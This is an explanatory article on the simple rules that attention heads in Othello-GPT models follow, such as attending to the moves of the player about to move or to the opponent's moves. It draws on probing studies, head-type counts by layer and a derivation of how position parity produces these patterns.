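# Simple Rules for Attention Patterns in Transformers Trained on Board Games

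## What does an attention head do in a transformer that has only seen game moves?

Othello-GPT is a family of small neural networks trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Each one is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which takes in a sequence of symbols called tokens and predicts the next one. Inside a transformer, units called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head gives each earlier token a weight, and in the board-game models those weights often follow a pattern simple enough to put in one sentence, for instance "the moves of the player whose turn it is, recent ones most". Such patterns interest researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a network's internal parts produce its output. Othello suits this research because a short program can calculate the true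 board after every move, so researchers can check their guesses about what a part of the network represents.

### The game and its move list

Othello is played by two players, Black and White, on an 8 by 8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with four discs in the centre, two of each colour on opposite diagonals, and Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player places a disc so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal row of the opponent's discs lies between it and another disc of the player's own colour, and then flips that row. If the new disc encloses several rows, the player must flip them all. A player must move if they have a legal move, and otherwise forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the colour with more discs showing wins.

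Once a square is filled, it stays filled, but its disc can change colour. Suppose the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, and the players choose C5, C6, D6 and E6 in turn. Black's C5 flips the white disc on D5, White's C6 flips it back, and Black's D6 flips it again. White's E6 then flips two discs, including the one Black just placed on D6. After four moves, D5 has changed colour three times although it never appears in the move list, and the disc on D6 is white although Black played it.

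Such a list is the whole input of the original Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built to find out whether a network could form some internal picture of a board it never sees. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square outside the central four. A4 is word 4 and H6 is word 58, so the opening above reaches the network as 21, 22, 28, 34. Nothing in those numbers indicates that C5 and C6 are neighbours, who made which move, or which discs flipped. (The starting position of these games is the mirror image of the Federation's, which changes the names of the squares and nothing else.)

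### The original Othello-GPT

The network has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, and it represents every token as a vector of 512 numbers. Li and colleagues trained one version on four fifths of about 140,000 championship games, with the rest held back for validation, and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. The synthetic version matters more here because later researchers reused its weights. It learns which moves are legal but no strategy, because if every legal move is equally likely in the training games, the best prediction gives them all the same probability.

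On games outside the training set, the model's top-ranked move is illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorizing particular games cannot explain this, because the error rate on the test games rose only to 0.02% when the researchers trained the model without any games that open with C5, a quarter of the game tree.

A full game of Othello has 60 moves. Nanda explains in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the network receives the first 59 and predicts the next move after each, so one game yields 59 predictions. He lists 61 tokens in the vocabulary, including one for passing, while Li and colleagues describe only the 60 squares.

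### From token to prediction

The model looks up each move in a table of learned vectors to get a starting vector of 512 numbers. Transformers also need some information about position, because attention by itself ignores order. Each layer then adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream, and each position has its own.

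Each layer makes two additions. Write $x_t^l$ for the stream at position $t$ on entry to layer $l$. First the heads of the layer add their outputs, then a second unit, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, adds its own:

$$x_t^{\text{mid}} = x_t^l + \sum_h \text{head}_h, \qquad x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_t^{\text{mid}})$$

The MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. In the design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced, the MLP processes each position separately, so it can combine information already present in one stream but cannot bring in information from another. After the last layer, a linear map turns the final vector into 60 scores, one per square, which become the probabilities of the next move.

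Only attention heads move information between positions in the move sequence. When the network predicts move 31, the residual stream it predicts from starts with only move 30 and its place in the sequence. Information about the first 29 moves has to come through the heads.

### Inside one head

Let $X$ be the table whose row $t$ is the residual stream at position $t$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every position: $Q = XW_Q$, $K = XW_K$, $V = XW_V$. Vaswani and colleagues then define attention as

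$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key. With a width of 512 and 8 heads, $d$ is 64.

The product $QK^\top$ holds a score for each pair of positions, the dot product of one position's query with the other's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from getting too large. If the numbers in a query and a key behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, and scores that large would put nearly all the weight on a single position and make the gradients used in training very small. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so each row becomes a set of positive weights that add up to 1. The table of these weights is the head's attention pattern, with one row for each current position (the query) and one column for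 each position it can draw on (the key).

One correction remains. A head that could draw on later positions would find the next move sitting in the input, and the network would have nothing to learn. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the remedy, the causal mask, as an extra term inside the softmax:

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)$$

Here $M$ is 0 where the key is at or before the query and minus infinity where it comes later. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so later moves get no weight, and every entry above the table's diagonal is 0. Row 0 has only one nonzero entry, which must be 1. For a game of 59 input moves, up to 1,770 weights in the table can be nonzero. The original Othello-GPT has 64 heads, each with its own table.

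As a made-up example, take the opening C5, C6, D6, E6, with positions counted from 0, and consider a head's attention from position 3, White's E6. Suppose the scaled scores are 2 for each of Black's two moves and 0 for each of White's. The exponentials are 7.39, 1, 7.39 and 1, which normalize to weights of 0.44, 0.06, 0.44 and 0.06. Black's moves receive 88% of the attention. White's moves still receive some because a softmax never gives exactly zero to a position that the mask allows. Saying that a head attends "only" to certain moves is therefore always an approximation, though it can be a very good one when the gaps between scores are larger.

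### Where a head attends and what it copies

The formula contains two separate jobs, and Elhage and colleagues pull them apart. In terms of single positions, the score between query position $t$ and key position $j$, and the output that the head adds at $t$, are

$$s_{tj} = \frac{x_t W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{out}_t = \sum_{j \le t} A_{tj}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

where $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix, which maps the result back to the full width. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only in the scores, as a single product. That product is the QK circuit, and it settles where the head attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$ appear only in the output, again as one product. They form the OV circuit, which settles what the head copies from the positions it attends to. (Both formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the stream before each layer reads it.)

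Their thought experiment separates where a head attends from what it copies. We run the network once and record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, the heads only add up linear copies of earlier streams. Two heads with the same attention pattern can therefore have quite different effects if their OV circuits pick out different parts of the stream.

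The information a head can copy also depends on its layer. In the first layer, the stream at the position of C5 holds little more than the fact that someone played C5 at that point. Five layers up, it holds what the lower layers have computed there, which may include much of the board after that move. A head that attends to a move at that depth is therefore copying intermediate results of the model's computation.

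### Mine, yours and empty

Researchers train a probe to find out what information a residual stream holds. For each square of the board, a linear probe, which goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), multiplies the stream by a matrix $W$ to get three scores. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the square's three possible states. Training adjusts $W$ but does not change the network. Because a linear probe can only add up numbers that are already in the stream, high accuracy indicates that the network itself has done the difficult computation needed to work out each square's state.

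Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes' error never fell below 20%, and it stayed under 30% even on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represents the board, it does not do so in a simple linear form.

The labels caused the problem. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own model with 8 layers and 8 heads on synthetic games. They then fitted linear probes with two sets of labels, the old set and a new one that marks each disc by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is. The table shows the percentage of squares each probe classified correctly in games it was not trained on.

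| Layer (counted from 1) | Black / white / empty | Mine / yours / empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

An accuracy of about 75% is only slightly better than a probe could achieve without any information about disc colour. Over the 59 positions of a full game, 30 of the 64 squares are empty on average, and whether a square is empty follows directly from whether its token has occurred. A probe that found every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score about 73%, so a probe trained on the old labels recovers almost no colour information from the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports nearly the same figures for the original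 synthetic model of Li and colleagues, so the result does not depend on one training run.

The choice of words makes such a difference because the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move. The network predicts Black's and White's moves alternately, and the rules treat the two players alike, so swapping all the colours on the board along with the turn leaves the legal moves unchanged. If the stream stores which discs belong to the player about to move, the number that stands for a given black disc changes sign with every move, positive when Black is about to play and negative when White is. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc of the player about to move and $-1$ for an opposing disc, and let $s$ be $+1$ when Black is to play and $-1$ when White is. The disc is black exactly when the product $s \cdot m$ is $+1$. A linear probe can only form weighted sums, and no weighted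 sum of $s$ and $m$ gives that product. Nanda suspects that the more powerful probes succeeded by computing the product. He also trained one linear probe on positions with Black to move and another on positions with White to move. Each was nearly perfect on its own half of the positions, and the directions they had learned for "black against white" were almost exactly opposite.

A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. To test for this, Nanda and colleagues changed the stream along the directions their probe had found, so that a disc passed from one player to the other, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 test cases, wrong predictions averaged 2.72 without the change and 0.10 with it. Hazineh and colleagues could also read much of the board from a single-layer model with a linear probe, but similar interventions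 suggested that the model's predictions did not depend on that information.

### Whose move lies how far back

"Mine" refers to the player about to move and "yours" to the player who has just moved. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) makes the same distinction with the labels "current" and "opponent". Both sets of labels are relative to the player whose move is being predicted. At position $t$ the network has received a move and must predict the reply, so the latest token is always the opponent's.

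As long as nobody passes, the distance in steps from the current position back to an earlier move determines whose move it was. Moves at even distances are yours, starting with the move just made at distance 0, and moves at odd distances are mine. After White's E6 in the example, Black is about to play, so D6 and C5, at distances 1 and 3, are mine. One move later White is about to play, and the same two tokens have become yours. A head that always attends to "my" moves must therefore shift its weight to the other half of the columns with each new row, which makes its attention pattern look like a chequerboard.

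A head that attends to "my" moves collects the squares where the player about to move has placed discs, although the opponent may since have flipped some of those discs. For example, Black's move to D6 remains a Black move for the rest of the game, even though White flipped the disc immediately.

Papers differ on which player's moves and discs they call "mine". *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) studies a smaller Othello model, with 6 layers and a width of 128, and uses the reverse of the convention here, so after White moves, White's discs count as "mine". It describes a head that attends to "the opponent's" moves, with the example of a high score from token 14 to token 13. Token 13 is at distance 1, which makes it a move by the player about to play, so under the definitions above the head attends to *my*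 moves.

### What counts as a rule

A rule for an attention pattern is a short procedure that computes the table of weights from the list of moves, without using any measurements from inside the network. It describes the outcome of the QK circuit but doesn't describe what the OV circuit copies. For example, a rule might give weight, from each position, only to the moves of the player about to move, with each move getting half the weight of the same player's following move. At position 3 of the example game, this rule predicts two thirds for D6, one third for C5 and nothing for White's moves. At position 0 there is no earlier move, so any rule must put all the weight on the current one. The made-up head from before, with 0.44 on each of Black's moves, would roughly fit the first part of this rule but not the second.

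## Which simple rules describe the heads of Othello-GPT?

Researchers have described six rules for the attention heads of Othello models. Rules that pick out one player's moves are by far the most common. The others pick out a single move, such as the latest or the first. In the table, $t$ is the current position and $d$ is the distance back from it. The third column gives the weight each rule puts on the move at distance $d$.

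| Rule | In words | Weight at distance $d$ | Example head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Moves of the player about to move, recent ones most | $r^{(d-1)/2}/Z_t$ for odd $d$, otherwise 0 | Layer 3 Head 2* |
| Yours | Moves of the player who has just moved, recent ones most | $r^{d/2}/Z_t$ for even $d$, otherwise 0 | Layer 2 Head 1* |
| Last move | The latest move, or the one before it | 1 at $d=0$ (or at $d=1$), otherwise 0 | Layer 5 Head 6* |
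| First move | The opening move of the game | 1 at $d=t$, otherwise 0 | Layer 7 Head 1* |
| Fixed distance | The move exactly $k$ steps back | 1 at $d=k$, otherwise 0 | L0H2 ($k=1$), L0H3 ($k=2$) |
| Named square | The move on one particular square, or the opening move if nobody has played there yet | Depends on the moves, not only on $d$ | L2H5 in a model of 6 by 6 Othello |

The names with an asterisk come from Hazineh and colleagues, who number layers and heads from 1. In the other names, numbering starts at 0. The number $r$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast the weight falls, and $Z_t$ is the sum that makes the row add up to 1. Most of the rules need an exception at the start of the game. For example, a head that attends to the move two back has no such move to attend to at that point.

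### One player's moves

Mine-heads attend to positions at odd distances, and yours-heads attend to positions at even distances. Besides the heads in the table, Hazineh and colleagues name Layer 1 Head 1 and Layer 2 Head 3 as mine-heads, and Layer 1 Head 4 and Layer 2 Head 5 as yours-heads.

They give no formula for how the weight falls with distance. The table uses the simplest candidate, in which each move gets $r$ times the weight of the same player's next move. At position 9, for example, the player about to move has made five moves, at distances 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. With $r = 1$, each gets 0.20. With $r = 0.5$, the weights are 0.52, 0.26, 0.13, 0.06 and 0.03, and with $r = 0.1$, the most recent move gets 0.90. All three heads would count as mine-heads, although the last puts little weight on the player's older moves.

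Two other groups found the same alternation using different methods. Nanda and colleagues studied how the original Othello-GPT registers that a square is no longer empty. They collected 4,569 partial games containing the move A4 and a matching set with A4 replaced by another legal move. For each head in the first layer, they measured how strongly its output indicated that A4 was empty, and compared the two sets. They had to separate the games by which player made the move, because two of the heads attend only to one player's moves and three attend only to the other's. They also show two heads whose attention switches between even and odd positions at every step.

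He and colleagues traced a single case in their smaller model. At move 8 of a randomly chosen game, the third layer updates its record of a few neighbouring squares. Head L2H5 brings in information from the current position and move 6, and head L2H2 brings in the rest from move 7. For each of these three sources, the head supplied between 105% and 113% of the layer's total contribution, which can exceed 100% because the other heads' small contributions add up to less than zero. L2H5 draws on distances 0 and 2, as a yours-head should, and L2H2 draws on distance 1, as a mine-head should. The paper swaps these two labels because it uses the reverse convention. He and colleagues make no general claim from this one game, and they inferred the heads' overall behaviour from attention patterns.

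The example also shows that the yours rule includes distance 0, the current position, at least for L2H5 in this game. The head copies that position's contents even though they are already in the residual stream and copying them again might be unnecessary.

### A single move

Hazineh and colleagues define last-move heads loosely. Such a head may attend to the latest token, which is the opponent's move, or to the token before it, which is the last move of the player about to play. Their examples are Layer 5 Head 6 and Layer 8 Heads 1 and 3.

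This type differs from the previous ones in degree. As $r$ approaches 0, a mine-head comes to attend only to distance 1, and a yours-head only to distance 0. A head with $r = 0.1$ could reasonably go into either category. Sorting such heads consistently requires a threshold, such as 95% of the weight on one move, but Hazineh and colleagues don't give one.

A first-move head puts all its attention weight on the opening move throughout the game, which appears as a vertical stripe in the first column of the attention table. The distance to that move grows by one with each row, so the move alternates between "yours" and "mine", and no rule based on odd and even distances can describe the head.

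Fixed-distance heads always attend the same number of steps back. In an 8-layer Othello-GPT with 25 million parameters, L0H2 carries information about the square filled one move ago to the current position, and L0H3 does the same for the square filled two moves ago. The model uses this information to mark the squares as occupied. Other first-layer heads may do the same over longer distances, but this is a conjecture.

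The evidence for these two heads comes from 50 games and concerns the information that reaches the current position. It does not rule out that the heads also give some weight to other moves. L0H2 could therefore be a mine-head with a very steep fall-off. L0H3 is harder to explain as a steep yours-head, which would put nearly all of its weight on distance 0 and very little on distance 2.

### The move on D5

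The named-square rule comes from a model of a smaller game. On a 6 by 6 board the players have 32 squares to fill besides the central four, and a transformer with 8 layers, 8 heads per layer and a width of 256 learned to predict legal moves there with 99.97% accuracy. Its head L2H5 attends to the move on D5. Before anyone has played D5, it attends to position 0 instead. If $m_j$ is the move at position $j$, the rule is

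$$A_{tj} = 1 \ \text{ if } m_j = \text{D5}, \qquad A_{t0} = 1 \ \text{ if no move up to } t \text{ is D5}$$

and every other weight is 0. Since a square stays filled, D5 can occur only once in a game, so the first condition never picks out two moves at the same time.

A linear probe can read from the residual stream which squares are empty. L2H5 stood out because, over 200 games, more of its output lay along the probe's directions than any other head's. The direction for D5 alone accounted for more than half of the variance in that output. The attention patterns from two random games then suggested the rule, and the head's weights, inspected later, were consistent with it.

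Unlike the other five rules, the rule for L2H5 produces a table that depends on when D5 was played. The tables for mine-heads and for heads that follow a first-move, last-move or fixed-distance rule depend only on how many moves the players have made, not on which squares they chose. Until D5 is played, L2H5 looks exactly like a first-move head. If D5 comes late in a game, most rows of the table fit the first-move rule, and anyone who labelled the head from that game alone would probably get it wrong.

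### Head types by layer

Hazineh and colleagues counted the heads of each type in every layer of their 8-layer, 8-head model of the original 8 by 8 game. The figures are percentages of the heads in a layer, and layers are numbered from 1.

| Layer | Mine | Yours | Last move | First move | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
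| 3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 62.3 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 49.9 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.6 |
| 7 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 28.8 | 49.5 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 26.5 | 23.4 | 25.8 | 24.2 |

Mine-heads and yours-heads together make up about 85% of the heads in the first six layers and 24% in the last two. They account for 70% of the whole model, or roughly 45 of its 64 heads. First-move heads appear only at the end of the model, and last-move heads only in layers 5 and 8.

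According to the paper's text, layers 1 to 4 consist only of mine-heads and yours-heads. This matches the table for layers 3 and 4, but the table puts three of the eight heads in layer 1 and two of the eight in layer 2 under "other" (one head is 12.5% of a layer). Hazineh and colleagues do not describe what the "other" heads attend to, either in the early layers or in layer 7, where they make up half the total.

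There is a second mismatch in layer 6. The text gives Layer 6 Head 1 as an example of a first-move head, but then says such heads appear only in layers 7 and 8. In the table, they make up 0.01% of layer 6. The same row has 12.6% under "other", which is almost exactly one head's share. Perhaps Layer 6 Head 1 looked like a first-move head in the game shown but failed the test used to make the table. A head like the one for D5 would behave this way, though nothing in the paper shows that Layer 6 Head 1 is such a head.

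The paper gives neither the criterion for that test nor the number of games used. Many of the percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of heads (28.8% of eight heads, for example, is 2.3), which suggests an average over games or positions in which some heads changed category. The pictures that accompany the labels come from a sample game, and the paper calls the categories rough. The share of mine-heads and yours-heads in layers 3 to 6 is too large to depend much on these details, but the split between first-move, last-move and "other" heads in layers 7 and 8 could easily change under a different criterion.

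Hazineh and colleagues suspect that the late change occurs because the model has largely computed whose disc is on each square by layer 5, so later layers have less need to attend to each player's moves. In the table, the drop comes after layer 6, where the accuracy of their linear probe also levels off. This timing fits their explanation, but they did not test it by removing heads.

They also remark that heads seem to attend over shorter distances in later layers. In the sample game, mine-heads and yours-heads in early layers attend to moves from the whole game, while those in later layers attend only to the nearest moves. In the formula, $r$ would be close to 1 in early layers and smaller in later ones. L0H2 and L0H3 don't fit this trend, because they are in the first layer but attend mainly to moves one and two steps back. Measuring the average attention distance of every head over many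 games would show whether the trend is real.

### Even distances minus odd distances

A simple score can replace part of the labelling by eye. For each position, we add up the head's weight on even distances, subtract its weight on odd distances, and then average over the $T$ positions of a game and over many games:

$$E = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(\sum_{d \text{ even}} A_{t,t-d} - \sum_{d \text{ odd}} A_{t,t-d}\right)$$

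A head that attends only to the opponent's moves scores 1, and one that attends only to "my" moves scores close to −1. Plotting each head's score as a coloured cell shows the whole network on one grid. In an 8-layer Othello-GPT, most heads score as mine-heads or yours-heads, which agrees with the count by Hazineh and colleagues. These heads typically give less weight to older moves, and their patterns barely change from game to game.

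The score has blind spots, which we can see by calculating what a perfect example of each rule would score over the 59 positions of a full game.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Yours-head | 1.00 |
| Last-move head, opponent's latest move | 1.00 |
| Mine-head | −0.97 |
| Last-move head, own latest move | −0.97 |
| First-move head | 0.02 |
| Named-square head | 0.02 |
| Equal weight on every available move | 0.05 |

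The mine-head's score does not reach −1 because at position 0 the head has to attend to the opponent's move. The score cannot distinguish a yours-head that covers the whole game from a head fixed on the latest move. It also cannot distinguish the three kinds of head that score near zero, because the distance to a fixed column is even at one position and odd at the next. For instance, L4H5 in the same 8-layer model is a last-move head, but identifying it as one requires looking at the attention pattern as well as the score.

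### Heads in different models

A head's name is only meaningful within one trained network. Each layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads along with their weights doesn't change the layer's output, and nothing in training ties a rule to a particular slot. For example, L2H5 attends to D5 in the 6 by 6 model, but it is a yours-head in the 6-layer model of He and colleagues.

Nanda and colleagues used the weights that Li and colleagues had released. Hazineh's group trained its own network of the same size on the same synthetic games, according to an earlier account of the project, Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang's *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*. The head numbers in the two networks should therefore be unrelated.

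Even so, the two descriptions of the first layer are nearly opposite. With heads numbered from 1, Nanda and colleagues list heads 4 and 7 as "my" heads and heads 1, 3 and 8 as "your" heads. Hazineh and colleagues have Head 1 as a mine-head and Head 4 as a yours-head, and their table implies three mine-heads and two yours-heads. The reversal may come from different definitions of "mine". Nanda and colleagues assign Black to "mine" at odd timesteps, and if they number the timesteps from 1, Black is the player who has just moved. In the terms used here, both papers would then agree on heads 1 and 4 and on the number of heads of each kind.

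The last-move heads also match. Layer 5 Head 6 becomes L4H5 when layers and heads are counted from 0, and L4H5 is the last-move head in the even-minus-odd picture. These matches could be coincidences, or some of the published patterns could come from the same released weights after all. Comparing the weights directly would settle the question. Without that comparison, it is safer to treat the general pattern as the finding and not to assume that head numbers in one paper refer to the same heads in another.

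The general pattern does hold when the model changes. He and colleagues trained a model with fewer layers, a quarter of the original width and no dropout (randomly switching off units during training), and still found heads for each player's moves. Hazineh and colleagues also found such heads in a model with a single layer of eight heads, again in a sample game. Chiu and colleagues report "my-turn" and "your-turn" heads in shallow networks, with first-move and last-move heads emerging only in the last layers of deep ones. The Hazineh and Chiu papers describe the same project, so they count as one piece of evidence.

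Hazineh and colleagues also trained a model with one layer and one head, which still plays legal moves about 95% of the time. They show no attention pattern for it, but a pure mine-head seems unlikely. With such a head, the model would get no information about the opponent's earlier moves, so it could not rule out the squares those moves had filled.

The eight-head version has mine-heads even though its predictions do not appear to depend on a representation of the board, so finding such heads in a network is not evidence that the network uses one. Heads in a single-layer model can use only the moves and their places in the sequence, so this information is enough to produce the alternation seen in mine-heads and yours-heads.

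## How does a head come to follow such a rule?

The mine-heads and yours-heads that Hazineh and colleagues found in their single-layer model can use only the moves and their positions in the sequence. Either player can fill almost any square over the course of a game, so the square a move fills gives little information about who played it. But counting from 0, Black moves at even positions and White at odd ones unless a player passes, so the QK circuit can separate the two players by position in the sequence alone.

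### One sign per position

Let $p_t$ be $+1$ if position $t$ is even and $-1$ if it is odd, and suppose a head's score between query position $t$ and key position $j$ is

$$s_{tj} = -a\,p_t\,p_j$$

with $a$ a positive number. Two positions an odd distance apart have opposite signs, so their score is $+a$. Two positions an even distance apart have the same sign, so their score is $-a$. The softmax turns these scores into weights proportional to $e^{a}$ and $e^{-a}$, which means that each of "my" moves gets $e^{2a}$ times the weight of each of "your" moves. For $a = 2$ the ratio is about 55 to 1. At position 9, where each player has made five moves, "my" moves then receive 98% of the attention. With $a = 1$ they would receive 88%.

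A head can produce this score from a single direction in the residual stream. Suppose the stream at each position $t$ contains $p_t u$, where $u$ is a fixed vector. Let $W_Q$ map $u$ to $c\,e$ and $W_K$ map it to $-c\,e$, where $e$ is a unit vector and $c$ is a number. The dot product of query and key is then $-c^2 p_t p_j$. In the original Othello-GPT, queries and keys have 64 dimensions, so the head divides the dot product by $\sqrt{64} = 8$, and $c = 4$ gives $a = 2$. If $W_K$ maps $u$ to $+c\,e$ instead, the head becomes a yours-head.

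Both the query and the key must contain the sign. If only the keys contained it and every query were the same, the head would favour Black's moves throughout the game, and its attention table would show vertical stripes instead of a chequerboard. Multiplying the two signs turns "Black or White" into "same player or other player". A linear probe cannot compute this product, but an attention head can, because attention scores are always computed by multiplying numbers from two streams.

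### Adding a preference for recent moves

The score so far treats all of a player's moves alike. A penalty that grows with distance changes that:

$$s_{tj} = -a\,p_t\,p_j - b\,(t-j)$$

One player's successive moves are two steps apart, so each move gets $r = e^{-2b}$ times the weight of the same player's next move, where $r is the number from the formulas for mine-heads and yours-heads. A value of $r = 0.5$ corresponds to $b \approx 0.35$, and $r = 0.1$ to $b \approx 1.15$. The table shows the resulting weights at position 9, with $a = 2$ in both columns.

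| Distance | Whose move | Signs only | Signs and penalty ($r = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yours | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| 1 | Mine | 0.196 | 0.503 |
| 2 | Yours | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| 3 | Mine | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| 4 | Yours | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 5 | Mine | 0.196 | 0.126 |
| 6 | Yours | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 7 | Mine | 0.196 | 0.063 |
| 8 | Yours | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 9 | Mine | 0.196 | 0.031 |

The head can do this without calculating distances, by scoring keys higher the later they come in the game, whatever the query. The penalty $-b(t-j)$ equals $-bt + bj$, and $-bt$ is the same for every key in a row. It therefore multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels when the softmax divides by their sum, so only $bj$ affects the weights. Because the causal mask hides everything after the current position, later visible keys are always closer to that position.

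These values of $a$ and $b$ are only illustrative. A linear penalty makes the weights fall by a constant factor with each extra step of distance, while a logarithmic penalty would leave more weight on old moves.

A model of 6 by 6 Othello, the one whose head L2H5 attends to D5, seems to have learned both ingredients. Its training games contained no passes, so whether a position was odd or even always identified the player. At the start, the model adds a learned vector for each position to the stream. Comparing these vectors suggests that they record whether a position is odd or even, and shows that nearby positions have more similar vectors than distant ones. This does not show that any particular head uses these similarities, because $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can amplify, reverse or discard them.

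### Colour features in a trained head

He and colleagues looked inside a trained head of their 6-layer model, which has about 1.2 million parameters, to explain the alternation that Nanda and colleagues had observed. They used dictionary learning, a method for splitting a network's internal vectors into parts that people can interpret. It trains a small additional network to rewrite each vector $x$ as a weighted sum of directions from a long list:

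$$x \approx \sum_k w_k\, d_k$$

Each direction $d_k$ is a dictionary feature, and $w_k$ measures how strongly it is active. Training favours sums with few active features, which is meant to make each feature represent a single fact, such as "the latest move was on this square". He and colleagues trained a separate dictionary with 1,024 features for the output of each attention layer and each MLP.

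The residual stream is the sum of these outputs and the initial vectors, so it can be written as a sum of features too. Putting that sum into the formula for an attention score gives

$$s_{tj} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_k \sum_l w_k^{(t)}\, w_l^{(j)}\; d_k\, W_Q W_K^\top d_l^\top$$

where $k$ runs over the features at the query position and $l$ over those at the key position. Each term belongs to one pair of features, and the largest terms show which pairs raise the score.

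Layer normalisation makes it hard to split the result into parts, because it divides the stream by its standard deviation, which depends on all the features together. He and colleagues treat the standard deviation as a constant, fixed at its actual value for the input. This makes the split possible without changing the result for that input. However, we cannot use the parts to predict exactly the effect of removing a feature, because removing it would also change the standard deviation.

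He and colleagues applied the method to a high attention score in head L1H0, from token 14 to token 13. At token 13, the most important contributors were the position embedding (the learned vector for that position) and two features from the first layer, one from its attention output and one from its MLP. All three indicate that White made the move. At token 14, the main contributors were the position embedding and a feature from the first layer's attention output, which both indicate a move by Black. They conclude that position embeddings and low-level features for the colour of the current move together produce the head's pattern.

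He and colleagues use the reverse convention and call L1H0 a head for the opponent's moves, but in this report's terms it is a mine-head. The signs match the derivation, since the score $-a\,p_t\,p_j$ is $+a$ with $+1$ for Black at the query and $-1$ for White at the key. In the trained model, several features on each side represent the sign, so $a$ would be the sum of the contributions from all their pairs.

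In a game without passes, the labels "Black's move" and "even position" apply to the same moves, so the analysis cannot show whether the first-layer features represent a player's colour or just the position's parity. Games with a pass could separate the two, because after a pass Black moves at odd positions.

The evidence for this mechanism is a single score, although He and colleagues say that L1H0 behaves this way fairly universally. About 75% of the features in each of their dictionaries were never or almost never active, which leaves roughly 250 in use. He and colleagues suspect that they set the penalty for using many features too low. A better dictionary might divide the same score among different features, but the position embedding's contribution does not depend on the dictionary.

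### From scores to weights

He and colleagues point out that their method explains individual attention scores but not their relative strengths. The softmax computes each attention weight from all the scores in its row, so changing one score changes every weight in that row.

Suppose the score from token 14 to token 13 is 2. If the scores for the other 14 available tokens are also 2, token 13 gets 7% of the attention. If they are all 0, it gets 35%. If the head follows the sign rule with $a = 2$, six other tokens also score 2 and the remaining eight score −2, so token 13 gets 14%. The explanation of the score could be the same in all three cases.

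This also means that a large contribution to a score may have no effect on the pattern. If a feature at the query position adds 5 to the score of every key, it looks important in the decomposition of any one score, but the attention weights would be the same without it. A colour feature affects the pattern only if its contribution differs between White's moves and Black's.

One way to check is to decompose the difference between two scores, because the softmax gives

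$$\ln\frac{A_{tj}}{A_{ti}} = s_{tj} - s_{ti}$$

For L1H0, the difference between the scores for tokens 13 and 12 would show which pairs of features make the head attend more to "my" last move than to the opponent's move just before it, because anything that raises both scores equally would cancel out. He and colleagues do not report this comparison, so they identify plausible contributors to the alternation but do not show how much of it each one causes.

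### Rules that need only the position

In the first layer, the stream at position $t$ is the sum of a vector $E_{m_t}$ for the move and a vector $P_t$ for the position. With $B = W_Q W_K^\top/\sqrt{d}$, and leaving out layer normalisation, the score has four parts:

$$s_{tj} = P_t B P_j^\top + P_t B E_{m_j}^\top + E_{m_t} B P_j^\top + E_{m_t} B E_{m_j}^\top$$

The part with $P$ on both sides has the same value in every game, so if it dominates, the head has one fixed attention table. The other three parts depend on the squares the players choose. The part with $P_t$ and $E_{m_j}$ can make a head attend to a move on a particular square. The part with $E$ on both sides could make it attend to earlier moves related to the latest one, such as those on the same diagonal.

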